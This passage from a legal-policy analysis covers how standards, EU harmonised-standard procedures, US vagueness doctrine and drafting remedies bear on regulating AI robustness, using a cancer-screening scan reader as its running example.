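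Even this arrangement only partly addresses the spring upgrade to scanner A. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to review, and where appropriate validate, changes to its own design before making them, but the upgrade changed another company's machine. The scan reader's manufacturer must collect feedback after sale, but it may learn of the problem late if no hospital complains.

A drafter who wants to use ISO/IEC 42001 could pair it with a product test in the same way. An illustrative clause, with placeholder numbers:

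> A court must presume that a provider used reasonable care if (1) the provider held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and (2) its system had detected at least 90% of the confirmed cancers in a sample of 200 or more, on the scanner model and software version in question. The regulator may adopt a later edition of the standard by rule. Providers then have one year to obtain a new certificate.

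Under this clause, the provider whose alarm was set at 70% would get no presumption for scanner B, regardless of its certificate. After the upgrade to scanner A, the provider would get no presumption for the new software version until it retested the reader, which gives it a reason to find out about upgrades. The state regulator, not ISO, would decide when a new edition counts.

The certificate could still cause legal problems in some states. In 1980 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down a rule that pharmacists must have graduated from a college accredited by a private organisation, because that organisation in effect set the legal requirement. The clause above is safer, since a provider without a certificate can still prove reasonable care by other evidence. This also helps small companies, for which an outside audit may cost more than the test on 200 cancers.

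## Relying on harmonised standards in European law

Under the AI Act, as with the FDA's recognised standards, following a standard is optional but makes compliance easier to prove. European law relies on standards more heavily, because Article 15 of the Act contains no test of its own. Legislators left the meaning of "an appropriate level" of robustness to a European standard that is still unfinished.

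### From a broad requirement to a test

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. In February 2026 the European Commission described how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The main steps are:

1. Request: the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, for standards on particular articles of the Act, and sets a deadline.
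2. Drafting: their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers but don't draft or vote.
3. Public enquiry: anyone interested can comment on the draft through a national body, and the national bodies vote on it.
4. Formal vote: the national bodies vote again on the revised text, unless they skip this step under the exceptional procedure for AI standards.
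5. Citation: the Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. Presumption of conformity: regulators must then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

Suppose a cited standard required providers to test on every scanner model named in their instructions and allowed a gap of at most five percentage points between them. The scan reader, with its 20-point gap, would get no presumption of conformity. A competitor with a three-point gap could show its test report, and a regulator who still thought the product breached Article 15 would have to prove it. Without the standard, both cases would depend on what "appropriate" means.

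The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", in the words of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. A standard on record-keeping would therefore give the provider of the scan reader no presumption of conformity on robustness. Annex ZA of a standard sets out its relationship to the legislation, including which requirements it covers. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people.

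The Commission cites a dated edition, so the committee cannot change the law by revising its own text. This avoids the problem in *Protz*. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Before citing a standard, the Commission applies a checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, that Article 15 itself would fail. The standard's wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

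### If no standard arrives

The legal duty applies with or without a standard. A provider without one has to choose its own tests and persuade the regulator that they were good enough. If no standard or official substitute exists, Article 43 also requires providers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, to have an outside body assess the system instead of assessing it themselves.

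The Commission can adopt "common specifications" under Article 41 as a substitute for harmonised standards. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request or miss the deadline, as long as it has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. Following the specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. But a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least as good, so they are harder to ignore than a standard.

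The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and it might issue guidance in the meantime. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published its own non-binding guidance, the *Robustness guideline*. Such guidance may help a provider choose its tests, but following it does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

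A drafter can avoid depending on the committee by writing a fallback into the law. An illustrative clause, with a placeholder number:

> The provider shall measure the detection rate by the method in the harmonised standard cited for this purpose. If the Commission has cited no such standard 12 months before this duty applies, the provider shall use the method in Annex A until the Commission cites one.

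Annex A could contain the test on 400 consecutive cancers. This test might be cruder than the committee's eventual method, but it would be available from the first day.

### Two missed deadlines and a failed vote

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. It updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August. According to European Parliament Research, CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The Commission had some warning, because about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

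In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The first draft to complete its enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management. It describes the procedures a company should have for keeping its AI systems lawful, as Article 17 requires. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft missed both thresholds for approval. Too few national members voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. It also drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee scheduled five days in London in March for the disputed ones.

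In June 2026 CEN and CENELEC approved the revised text as EN 18286. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed it as published in July, while European Parliament Research puts publication in October. Neither date matters much legally, because the presumption of conformity depends on citation in the Official Journal. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC expected the Commission to cite the standard later in the year. Once cited, EN 18286 would support a presumption about the provider's procedures, but not about how many tumours its system finds on scanner B.

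A company that already holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 might expect it to count instead. The Commission considered this and rejected it for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A missed tumour that never led to a complaint might hardly register as the first kind of risk, but it is plainly the second. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also ask companies to assess effects on individuals.)

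CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 out to enquiry in early 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. According to ETUC's newsletter, the standard is not intended for harmonisation under the Act. A buyer therefore can't assume that a standard with "EN" in front of its number gives a presumption of conformity.

### Where the robustness standard went

The robustness standard has changed its place twice since work on it began:

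| Date | Where robustness was |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | In a single framework for trustworthy AI |
| May 2025 | In Part 2 of that framework, "Accuracy and robustness", numbered prEN 18229-2 |
| February 2026 | Still in Part 2, with the working group's final version about to go to the Commission |
| July 2026 | In none of the three listed parts: logging, transparency and human oversight |
| August 2026 | In a new Part 5, "Robustness", planned as EN 18229-5 |

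The last row comes from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, which gives 4 August as the starting date. DIN gives the same date for Part 4, on accuracy. Perhaps the committee separated the topics so that the easier ones could go ahead. The part on logging and the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had already gone to enquiry in May.

The number prEN 18229-2 now refers to a draft on transparency, but some sources are out of date. DIN's page for it has the old title above a summary that mentions only transparency, and AESIA's guide still names it as a reference for accuracy and robustness. If a hospital signed a contract in 2025 that required robustness "in accordance with prEN 18229-2", it might now find that the number refers to a document about what to tell users. Anyone who cites a draft should give its title and date as well as its number.

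Even a finished Part 5 may not contain the figure a regulator needs. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". If the robustness part is as general, it cannot specify how many tumours a scan reader should find. Tamponi and colleagues had already found that the planned standards lacked this kind of detail.

A general standard could still require each provider to choose a pass mark and test against it. It is doubtful that this would satisfy the Commission's checklist, because providers would have some room to choose arbitrarily. Much would depend on how strictly the standard controlled the choice.

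### Testing with ISO/IEC 24029 meanwhile

Until Part 5 is ready, a provider could use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, to help show that its system complies with the Act. None of the series' three parts creates a presumption of conformity.

Part 1 is a technical report that gives an overview of existing methods. ISO published it in 2021, and CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) is the identical European edition. The report provides background, so an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a product.

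Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves as specified for every input in a defined region, such as every image within 40 brightness steps of a particular scan. Such a proof is very strong evidence about small changes. But nobody can define the region "all images from scanner B" mathematically, so Part 2 is of limited use for the shift that matters most to the second hospital.

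Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most useful for distribution shift. A draft by ISO/IEC (2025), whose ballot closed in April 2026, distinguishes robustness within the system's intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background noise would test robustness within the domain, and Austrian German would test robustness outside it.

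The second category also includes familiar inputs in new proportions. In another of the draft's examples, a speech system's intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but the system is then used with a group that is 80% male. The two hospitals differ in the same way, so the fall from 93% to 81% would count from the first day, which it would not under NAIC's definition of drift.

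A tester can assess such a shift by measuring how far performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop is below a threshold that the organisation chose before the assessment and justified in writing. If the provider chose 15 points, the scan reader would pass on the 12-point drop between the hospitals and fail on the 20-point drop between the scanners. With a threshold of 25 points, it would pass on both. The draft lists the task, the setting and good practice as factors that organisations are to consider, but it gives no figure.

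This rule also does not allow for chance. If the tester used 100 tumours from each scanner and measured a drop of 20 points, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30. A provider with a threshold of 15 points would fail on the measured result, even though the true drop might be less than 15.

The draft is stronger on procedure. Testers must examine each disturbance separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, such as a new scanner together with a different mix of patients. Once the system is in use, its operator must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds as before. An inspector could check whether the provider had relaxed a threshold after testing by comparing its date and wording with those of the test report.

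That check has a gap because the draft lets a provider that sets no threshold at the start of a project set one later, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The provider could therefore see roughly how its model performs and then choose a threshold it expects to meet. A law that relies on Part 3 should set the threshold or require the provider to file one before any test under the unexpected conditions.

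The draft's categories also don't match the Act's. The draft treats resistance to adversarial examples as a form of robustness within the intended domain, while Article 15 of the Act puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

### New dates, and separate treatment for machinery

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and a year later to products such as medical devices. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that, as standards fell behind, the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old dates. According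 to its second recital, the compliance burden is heavier than expected partly because standards were delayed.

Fixed dates are better for enforcement than dates tied to JTC 21's progress, which would have given companies with employees on the committee some influence over when their own duties began. But the duties may begin before the robustness standard is ready. The quality-management draft took about eight months from the start of its enquiry to approval. If Part 5 takes as long, its enquiry has to begin by about April 2027 for approval before the December deadline, and the Commission still has to assess and cite it. The scan reader's provider has eight more months because its system is a medical device.

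Older systems may have even longer to comply. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. An upgrade to someone else's scanner would not change the design of the scan reader, so it would not end the exemption.

The amending law also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

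Ståhl and Romani, who write for the trade union confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI should brake when somebody steps in front of it. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who appears from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". They are right as a matter of law, because following a standard gives a presumption of conformity only with requirements that the legislation contains. If the Machinery Regulation contained no duty to keep such a record, a standard on logging could not create one.

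The forklift is still subject to the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and its rules on safety components that use machine learning. But a manufacturer designing a braking system today has to guess how much of the AI Act will reappear in 2028.

### Private drafters and public law

If Part 5 does limit how far performance may drop, a private organisation's committee will in practice decide what Article 15 requires. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show why this worries people.

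The first case concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because the crushed rock used to build it contained pyrite and swelled. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the rock's supplier. In October 2016 the court ruled that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the court could interpret the standard for this kind of rock. It also emphasised that the Commission must monitor how standards bodies do their work. However, the presumption did not determine whether the rock was of proper quality under Irish sales law. A hospital that sued the scan reader's provider over a contract could probably argue that a certificate of conformity did not settle the dispute either.

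The second judgment, in March 2024, concerned a request to the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The request came from Public.Resource.Org, the non-profit that had won its copyright case in Washington, and the Irish group Right to Know. The court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

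The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because they have no legal effect. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public should see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Her inquiry followed a complaint in July 2025 from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group said that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and it wanted the minutes, the experts' affiliations and the names of consultants' clients. When it asked the Commission for the affiliations, the Commission replied it did not hold them. The group had raised similar concerns before. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the standards bodies'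 code of conduct, which includes a commitment to transparency. The code also restricts participants from revealing who else took part.

The secrecy could matter for a rule on distribution shift. If a company's product lost 12 points on a new scanner, the company would prefer a 15-point limit on such losses to a 10-point one. A hospital reading the finished standard would not know whether that company had proposed the 15-point limit.

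The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure comes from a survey answered by 146 of 195 eligible participants, and ETUC's newsletter cautions that the result may not be representative. If the smallest possible majority of respondents, 74, belonged to those groups and everyone who didn't answer worked for industry, the share would be 38%. "Independent" experts may also have corporate clients, which is why the complaint asked for their names.

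The main defence of the system is that it draws on expertise legislators lack. Few of them could write a test for a neural network, and most people with the skill to do so work for companies that build these networks. The Commission adds that AI providers would be shut out of the committee if its members had to declare that they have no conflict of interest, as members of the Commission's own expert groups must. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, because an engineer could still explain how scanners differ if the minutes named their employer.

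On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records her view that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews their standards meaningfully before approving them. She also made non-binding suggestions for more openness. The announcement two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), took its headline from those suggestions.

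A committee's expertise justifies letting it choose the method more than letting it choose the limit, because the limit is a value judgement, like the three-point margin for the scan reader. Legislators could set the limit themselves and ask JTC 21 only how to measure whether a system meets it. They would still have to check which measure JTC 21 chooses, since AUC alone would have missed the excess recalls in London.

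## Withstanding a challenge for vagueness

If nobody has defined a phrase like "an appropriate level" of robustness, a provider facing a fine can argue that the phrase is too unclear to enforce. American lawyers call this defect vagueness, and a court that finds a law vague can refuse to apply it. The EU has a related principle, legal certainty, but its courts usually interpret an unclear law instead of striking it down.

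### The American test

The US Constitution forbids governments to take away liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts have long understood this to rule out laws so unclear that people have to guess what they mean. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that people need a fair chance to know what the law forbids, so that they can avoid it. The law must also give police, judges and juries standards explicit enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

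Richard Grayned joined a protest outside an Illinois high school. The city prosecuted him under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The court upheld the ordinance because people could judge a disturbance by its effect on the school's normal activities. Those normal activities served much the same purpose as a baseline in a law on distribution shift.

How much clarity courts require depends on the kind of law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop near Chicago challenged a village rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the rule, saying that courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can read the law before they act and can ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness if the penalties are civil or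 if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing, and they tolerate the least if the law might restrict protected speech. They would therefore be lenient with a civil rule about scan readers, but probably not with a rule about what chatbots may tell people.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause of a federal statute as too vague. The statute set a 15-year minimum sentence for illegal gun possession by people with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. The clause counted as a violent felony any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate its danger, rather than assess what the defendant had actually done. One of Samuel Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, and the statute gave judges no way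 to decide whether the typical owner keeps such a gun in a cupboard or takes it to a robbery. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real conduct.

A drafter can avoid this problem by writing the legal test for a particular system in stated conditions. A ban on general-purpose models that pose "a serious risk in ordinary use" would have the same problem, because nobody can say what the ordinary use of such a model is.

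A company can bring a facial challenge, which attacks the wording of a law, or an as-applied challenge, which attacks only the law's application to that company. If a facial challenge succeeds, the state usually cannot enforce the provision against anyone, while a successful as-applied challenge leaves the law in force for others. Facial challenges are harder to win. In *Hoffman Estates* the court required the shop to show that the rule was vague in all its applications. *Johnson* later held that a few clear cases do not save a law that is otherwise hopelessly vague, but courts still tend to reject a challenge from a company whose own conduct the law clearly covers.

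### Three phrases under the test

Suppose an American state required scan readers to have "an appropriate level of robustness" and attached a civil fine. The requirement would probably survive a vagueness challenge, because the Supreme Court upheld similarly loose wording even in a criminal case, *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). The federal rule in that case told drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable, and, where feasible". After one company's truck exploded in the Holland Tunnel and injured about 60 people, the company argued that the rule was too vague to support a prosecution. The Court disagreed, partly because the law punished only those who knowingly broke the rule.

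But a provider does not know which changes its system must withstand, whereas a driver knows what a tunnel is. A regulator could fine one provider for a 12-point drop between hospitals and ignore another's 20-point drop between scanners, the kind of arbitrary enforcement that *Grayned* warned about. The phrase would probably survive a facial challenge, and more easily if the statute listed factors such as the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider that had tested nothing would lose an as-applied challenge too, since no reading of "appropriate" allows that. The provider whose reader fell from 92% to 85% after the spring upgrade would have a better case if the regulator had never indicated that a seven-point drop was too large.

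"Reasonably foreseeable risk" is safer because American courts have used the idea in negligence cases for well over a century. In 1913 the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating some matter of degree. Published evidence also makes a risk easier to foresee. Since de Vries and her colleagues reported in 2023 that recall rates had tripled after a software upgrade, a provider can hardly claim that trouble after the next upgrade was unforeseeable.

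A numerical threshold is the safest of the three. If a law requires a system to detect at least 90% of 200 confirmed cancers, everyone knows what the regulator has to prove. The proof may still be difficult, as it was with the inconclusive result of 85 out of 100. But the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Williams* (2008) that a law is vague if it is unclear which fact has to be proved, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. The other terms in the rule must also be clear. "Confirmed" should come with a follow-up period, because some tumours surface years later. A rule that 90% of a chatbot's answers must be free of "subversion" would still be vague because of the word "subversion".

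A technical term is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if the people who must obey the law already agree on what it means. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Several rates were current, and the locality had no clear boundary. The court contrasted this wording with technical terms that the people affected know well enough to apply correctly. A year earlier it had upheld a New York law against falsely selling meat as "kosher", because the trade knew what the word meant.

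"Sensitivity" resembles "kosher" in this respect, since testers all calculate it by dividing the cancers detected by all the cancers present. "Robustness" is more like "current rate of wages", because researchers measure it in several ways.

### "Dataset" in California

A court has applied this reasoning to an AI statute. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. It lists twelve topics for the summary, including the period in which the data were collected, which would help anyone looking for distribution shift. xAI sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement while the case continued, but Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026.

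The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the judge's order. xAI objected that the statute did not define "dataset", but the judge noted that the company used the word "with ease" throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the industry found it ambiguous. He accepted that "high-level summary" might be unclear on its own, but the statute followed it with a precise list. xAI also objected that the list was not exhaustive. The judge thought an incomplete list was probably enough, since appeals-court precedent allows a law to list no factors at all.

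xAI also asked whether it had to describe systems that it licensed from others. Because it had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it had any such systems, the judge did not answer. He left open the difference between "training" data and "development" data until there was more evidence, including evidence of how the industry uses those terms.

The ruling is encouraging for drafters but preliminary, because the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on the evidence so far. xAI published a limited disclosure the day after it sued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), so the case may eventually depend on what that disclosure left out. The dispute has since reached the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief filed there in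 July in favour of transparency.

That appeals court has been stricter about another Californian law, which covers the design of online services for children. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that it kept an injunction against several provisions because terms such as "materially detrimental", "well-being" and "best interests of children" were probably too vague. California argued that "best interests" already had a meaning in family law, but the judges did not accept that this meaning carried over. A drafter who borrows a settled term therefore needs to take it from the field the law regulates. For example, the meaning of "robustness" in structural engineering would not help the provider of a scan reader understand what the law requires.

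xAI has also challenged a Minnesota ban on software that generates nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims, and the court refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI did plead vagueness against Colorado. On 9 April 2026 it sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the 2024 Act on algorithmic discrimination. The fifth of six claims in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is that the Act was unconstitutionally vague. Violations carried a penalty of $20,000 each.

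Much of the claim consists of questions. The Act covered discrimination based on a "perceived" characteristic, and xAI asked who had to perceive it. The Act exempted efforts to "redress historical discrimination", and xAI asked whether that included discrimination against Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. A developer had to notify the attorney general after a "credible report" of discrimination, and xAI asked whether one consumer's complaint would be enough. The company also objected that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" were "undefined and uncertain".

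The question about credible reports is a good one, because a developer has to know when its 90 days to notify the attorney general begin. The objection to "reasonable care" is weak for the same reasons that support "reasonably foreseeable risk". The Act applied if AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which included "any use" of the system to generate content on which someone based the decision. xAI complained that this covered virtually all uses of AI, but that objection seems to confuse vagueness with breadth, since a very broad law can still be clear.

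The complaint also states that Grok, xAI's chatbot, "is" a high-risk system under the Act. xAI needed to say so to show that the law affected it and that it could sue. But the complaint argues elsewhere that the Act does not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and a judge might respond to that argument as Judge Bernal did to the one about "dataset". xAI could reply that it knew the Act covered Grok but not what the Act required it to do.

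xAI tried to avoid the lenient test for business regulation by arguing that the Act controlled Grok's speech and therefore needed "narrow specificity". If a court agreed, even some ordinary regulatory wording could be at risk. For software that only ranks job applications or reads scans, the argument would be harder to make.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, alleging that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting efforts to increase diversity. A federal statute gives the United States a right to join equal-protection cases of general public importance, and the court admitted the department on that basis. The department's intervention therefore has little bearing on vagueness.

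Three days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung stayed the case at the parties' joint request. Under the order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the attorney general may not investigate or otherwise begin enforcement for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The ban covers the 2024 Act and any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. xAI must file the motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the state adopts final rules to implement the law.

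The order grants the stay for practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and does not rule on vagueness or any of xAI's other constitutional claims. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* says in its headline that a federal court blocked enforcement, but the court approved terms that both sides had proposed.

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* counts xAI's 28 days from the Act's repeal in May, but under the order they run from the final rules. xAI had filed neither an amended complaint nor the motion when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its copy of the docket, on 16 November. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 1 January, when the replacement law starts, the motion would be due by 29 January. The judge in California took 47 days from motion to ruling. At the same pace, the ban on enforcement would cover violations until the end of March.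 Individuals cannot sue under the new law either, so it may have little practical force during those months.

Waiting for the rules makes legal sense, because *Hoffman Estates* requires a federal court to consider how the enforcing agency has narrowed a state law. The new law applies to software that "materially influences" a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. Suppose the Denver employer's software ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 50 applications. The software has plainly influenced the result for the applicant ranked 400th. If the manager reads all 500, the answer is less obvious, and rules with examples could settle it before xAI can challenge the law.

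### Legal certainty in Europe

Legal certainty requires EU rules to be clear and precise enough for people to foresee how they apply, especially if the rules impose costs or penalties. The EU's Court of Justice can annul legislation that fails this test, but it is fairly tolerant of open-ended terms.

In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to penalise pollution from ships caused by "serious negligence", which the directive did not define. The court upheld the directive. Negligence was a familiar idea in every member state's law, and the court read "serious" as requiring a patent breach of a duty of care. The directive also left national laws to define the offences in more detail. A provider could distinguish the case because Article 15 of the AI Act applies directly, without national laws to fill it in, and "robustness" has no comparable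 history in European law.

The provider would still probably lose. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered the conviction of a supermarket manager who had sold products, such as vitamin C, that French law reserved for pharmacies. The law defined medicinal products in rather general terms, but the court held that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals should take special care to assess the risks of their work. The EU's Court of Justice has adopted this reasoning. A court would probably expect a company that sells cancer-detection software to have consulted a lawyer.

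Official guidance can make an open term more predictable. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying several articles, including Article 15. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a price-fixing case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving good reasons. But guidelines do not bind the court, and the Commission can change them.

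In *Schenker* (2013), the court held that companies that had broken competition law could not avoid a fine on the grounds that a lawyer or a national competition authority had led them to think their conduct was legal. A provider that followed a consultant's reading of "appropriate" might therefore still have to pay a fine. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, so unclear wording may reduce the fine even if it does not excuse the breach.

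### Drafting remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to define the vague term. A statute could keep "appropriate level of robustness" and add that, for a scan reader, it means a detection rate no more than three percentage points below the declared rate on any scanner model named in the instructions. Such a definition is easy to write, but this approach is hard to maintain because the legislature needs separate definitions for credit scoring, recruitment and so on. A definition can also replace one unclear term with another. Colorado has replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which the attorney general now has to explain.

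Examples have a smaller drawback, and they helped to save California's "high-level summary". The drawback is that courts may use the list to narrow the general words. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had ordered undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector found them. The Supreme Court held that a ban on destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" did not cover the fish, partly because the neighbouring words suggested objects that store information. If a law on distribution shift gave only scanners as examples, a court might similarly decide that it did not cover a change in patients. The drafter can reduce this risk by choosing varied examples, such as a new scanner, an older group of patients and a change in how hospitals label images.

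Under a knowledge requirement, the regulator would have to prove that a provider knew its system was performing below the legal standard. This makes a vagueness challenge much harder to win, but it gives providers a reason not to test. A provider that never retested its reader after the upgrade would not know that detection had fallen to 85%. The law should therefore punish failure to run a specified test regardless of knowledge, and require proof of knowledge only for heavier penalties, such as those for keeping a system on sale after a failed test. Adding "knowingly" also does little to fix a term that nobody understands, because a provider that cannot tell what "appropriate" means cannot know that its system is inappropriate.

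An advance ruling lets a company ask before it acts. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, already gives advisory opinions. It can withdraw one, but does not proceed against a company that relied on it in good faith, disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when told. The AI Act offers something similar in its regulatory sandboxes, where a provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines. An illustrative clause for the scan reader, with a placeholder number:

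> A provider may ask the regulator in writing whether a proposed test satisfies this duty. The regulator shall answer within 60 days and publish the answer, omitting trade secrets. The regulator shall not fine the provider for using an approved test. The approval ends when the provider changes the model or learns that a hospital uses a scanner version the request did not cover.

Without the last sentence, an approval granted before the upgrade would still protect the provider after it. The regulator also needs staff who can judge a test plan within 60 days. Large companies will probably ask most of the questions, but publishing the answers lets smaller ones use them too.

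Under a notice-and-cure provision, the regulator tells the company what is wrong and gives it time to fix the problem before imposing any penalty. This makes a vague duty specific, at least for that company. Colorado's new law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, although Taft notes that repeat offenders are excluded. McDermott adds that the cure provision will expire after three years.

A binding right to cure protects a company better than a promise of restraint. Colorado's attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement doesn't bind future decisions or explain which violations are egregious. The objection is sound. In *United States v. Stevens*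 (2010), a free-speech case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to uphold an unconstitutional statute merely because the government promised to use it responsibly.

But a company that knows it will get a warning has less reason to look for problems itself, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, 8 in 1,000 have cancer, and the upgrade lowers detection from 92% to 85%. The system misses 56 more cancers a year, or about nine during a 60-day cure period. The law could postpone the fine for those 60 days but require a second human reader from the day of the notice.

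## Keeping the rule effective after deployment

A regulator can send a notice about the fall from 92% to 85% after the scanner upgrade only if somebody has detected it. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the AI Act calls for continuous monitoring, not just one-time certification. A law has to specify who measures the system's performance in use, who compares it with the approved test record, who reports a serious difference, and who then corrects the system or withdraws it.

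### Checking outcomes

The most direct check is to compare the system's outputs with the correct answers. When the scan reader recalls a woman, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer, but the tumours it misses can take years to surface.

Having human readers check some of the cleared scans shortens the wait but finds few missed cancers. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer and the system detects 85% of cases, it misses 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women. At a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year, a human reader who checks a random tenth of the cleared scans will find about one missed cancer a year, even if the reader makes no mistakes.

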